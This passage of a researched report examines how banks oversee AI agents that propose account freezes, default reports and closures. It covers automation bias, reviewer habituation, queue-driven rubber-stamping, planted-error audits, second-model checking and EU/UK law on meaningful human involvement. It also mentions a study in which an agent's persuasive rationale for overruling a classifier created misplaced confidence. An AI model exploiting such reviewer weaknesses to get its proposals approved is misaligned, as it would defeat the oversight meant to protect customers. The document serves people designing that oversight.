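The quotations probably helped because students could check them against the file. Explanations that a reviewer cannot check seem to help less. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding analysis written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) found in a test that an agent's coherent rationale for overruling a classifier created misplaced confidence.

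A better display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to check an agent's work using a new display. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reviewer deciding whether to report a default should therefore see the payment record itself, not just the agent's explanation of why it thinks the borrower is late.

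#### Reviewers may defer most when the AI is harsh

False defaults and wrongful freezes are errors against the customer, which people may be less likely to correct when an AI makes them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, attributed to either a person or an AI system. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the experts were more than 1,300 Greek teachers. They corrected lenient marks at similar rates whether the marker was said to be a person or an AI, but corrected harsh marks less often when they thought an AI had given them. Teachers who described themselves as confident with technology were among the least likely to object. Bank staff might behave differently, which a bank could test by varying whether a proposed freeze is labelled as coming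 from a person or an AI.

People also correct fewer errors when correcting them takes more work, according to a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a reviewer can approve a freeze with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the bank is encouraging approval.

Experience offers some protection against relying too much on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance in studies of experts doing tasks that matched their real work. But wrong suggestions can still badly mislead experts. In an older experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category, and only 46% when it suggested the wrong one.

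#### What lending data show

Evidence from real lenders is mixed. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) used data from LendingClub, a US lending platform that picked some borrowers at random for human review. Reviewers raised interest rates, and their increases helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's predictions.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender whose loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. On average, the officers' changes lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. Officers did better when they used information hard to put into a model, such as whether a borrower's family would help, and worse on complex applications and during busy hours. The calculation covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any benefit from officers refusing bad loans that the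 AI had recommended. Neither lending study measured harm to customers.

#### Scrutiny can fade with experience

Reviewers may also become less careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell by half. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with all code.

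The AI agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Even so, a bank that finds its reviewers reliable in the first month should test them again in the sixth.

### How many reviewers a bank needs

The number of reviewers a bank needs is

N × m ÷ (60 × H × a)

where N is the number of proposals a day, m is the minutes per case, H is the productive hours in a shift and a is the share of staff at work. Suppose agents send people 600 proposals a day, each reviewer has six productive hours and 85% of staff are present.

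| Minutes per case | Where the figure comes from | Hours of review a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Average for attorneys at the Los Angeles court | 40 | 8 |
| 8 | The earlier example of serious actions | 80 | 16 |
| 14 | Research assistants applying the full checklist to the court's cases | 140 | 28 |

If the bank hires eight reviewers and each case takes eight minutes, they can review only 306 a day. The backlog grows by 294 a day and reaches 1,470 after five working days. A new case then waits almost five working days, so a refusal of documents under a letter of credit could miss its deadline. Sorting the queue by deadline would prevent this, but the other cases would wait longer.

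Published staffing estimates can leave little room for absences. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates a team of 12 to 14 analysts, assuming 255 alerts a day, 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per analyst. Those assumptions require slightly more than 14 analysts, even with no absences.

Reviewers may respond to a backlog by checking less. In the mathematical model from *Queue & AI* (2026), each minute of review delays more drafts when the queue is longer, so reviewers let more drafts through unchecked, including riskier ones. To prevent this, a bank could stop its agents from making new proposals, except urgent ones, once the queue is full.

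More accurate agents may not solve the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half. Human inspectors are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. If 2% of the bank's 600 daily proposals are wrong and reviewers miss a quarter of those, three wrong actions take effect each day.

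### Telling real review from reflexive approval

Hsu and colleagues propose using a bank's approval logs to judge whether its human reviewers really check what they approve. The main signs are how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and how many planted errors they catch.

A very short review time can show that a reviewer did not check the evidence, since nobody can check a 55-page case file in nine seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because it may include time in the queue. Yu and colleagues found that code reviewers took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones, while writing fewer comments. A bank should therefore measure how long a reviewer has the evidence open, although this does not show that they read it.

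Edit and rejection rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong. If 1% of proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects 1%, but so does someone who rejects proposals at random at that rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends recording four separate outcomes:

- the reviewer corrects a machine error;
- the reviewer accepts a machine error;
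- the reviewer changes something that was correct;
- the reviewer refers an unclear case to someone else.

To find the errors that reviewers accepted, the bank has to have somebody else re-examine a sample of approved cases.

A bank can measure a reviewer's catch rate directly by inserting proposals it knows to be wrong, such as a default report for a borrower who has paid, and blocking them from taking effect if the reviewer approves them. Judging one reviewer takes many tests. A reviewer who catches 8 out of 10 errors could have a true catch rate from about 49% to 94%, while catching 40 out of 50 narrows the range to about 67% to 89%. A reviewer who spends eight minutes on each case handles 45 a day. If one case in 200 is a test, collecting 50 results takes 222 working days. Testing more often would be quicker, but reviewers might start to expect errors and look harder than usual. It may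 be better to measure teams than individuals.

None of these measures yet has a validated threshold for adequate review. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between log indicators and an agent's level of autonomy needs field testing. They also leave open which patterns show careful review, and whether tests for complacency predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. They want safeguards against using the results to punish staff, who might otherwise reject sound proposals to look careful. For now, logs provide stronger evidence of bad review than of good review. IMDA suggests only that low override rates and short response times may be warning signs.

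Banks can still try to make approvals less automatic. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of consecutive approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, and requiring them to give a reason whether they agree or disagree. These steps take time, so a bank might reserve them for actions such as closing an account or calling in a mortgage.

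### When a signed decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include refusing an online credit application. Closing someone's only bank account would probably qualify too, but waiving a $40 fee would not.

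The law allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If a bank relies on a contract or consent, the customer can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision. The article protects individuals, not companies, and the US has no general federal equivalent.

A decision can still count as solely automated under article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it off. European data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The court found that human involvement in those decisions was little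 more than symbolic. The same could be true of a bank employee's review if the employee approves every account closure an agent proposes.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. The agency had argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

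SCHUFA involved two companies, so it does not directly cover cases where a bank's agent recommends an action and the bank's own employee approves it. Its reasoning may well apply to them too. A log showing that staff accepted 99.8% of an agent's recommendations could then be evidence against the bank, although the agent might simply be accurate. The bank would need to show that its reviewers had examined the cases and could have decided differently.

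In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh that claim against the customer's rights. A bank therefore needs a record of what its agent relied on in making such a decision.

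The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's version of GDPR article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant automated decisions in more circumstances, though tighter limits apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

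The act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how much the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. A UK bank can therefore let an agent make more decisions alone than before, but it cannot avoid the safeguards by having someone click "approve" without reading the case.

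### Could a second automated check do better?

Given how much human reviewers miss, a bank might reasonably prefer a second AI model to a tired person. A model can check the 600th case of the day as thoroughly as the first, provided it can see the records. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how much access to records matters by planting errors in AI-written briefs about company accounts and asking another model to review them. Each lookup showed the reviewer one line of a company's statement. The reviewer caught none of the errors without lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The test used only 25 faulty briefs for each number of lookups, but it suggests that a checker is almost useless if it reads only the first agent's explanation.

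Different models also catch different errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The test did not count false alarms, which would matter a great deal to a bank with a limited number of reviewers.

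Bank records have omissions, such as a payment holiday that a clerk agreed to by phone and never wrote down. In an invented example, 100 proposals are wrong, and the mistake can be found in the records for 80 of them. A second model catches 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. A tired reviewer catches 40 of the 80 but finds five of the other 20 by phoning customers.

| Check | Caught where the records reveal the error | Caught where they do not | Total caught |
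|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 72 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 72 |
| Tired reviewer | 40 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 45 |
| Both, if their misses are unrelated | 76 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 81 |

The second model is much better than the tired reviewer in this example, which is a strong argument for automated checking. But the model misses every error that the records do not reveal. If those errors have a common cause, such as a call centre that stopped recording payment holidays, they could affect thousands of customers at once. A second copy of the same model might also miss more of the visible errors, because it could make the same mistakes as the first.

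Using both a second model and a human reviewer catches the most errors, as long as the reviewer does not check less carefully because a model has already checked. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. A bank could have the second model compare every proposal with the records and have reviewers focus on what a model cannot check, for example by phoning the borrower before reporting a default. In the EU and UK, a decision that two models check and no person examines still counts as solely automated.
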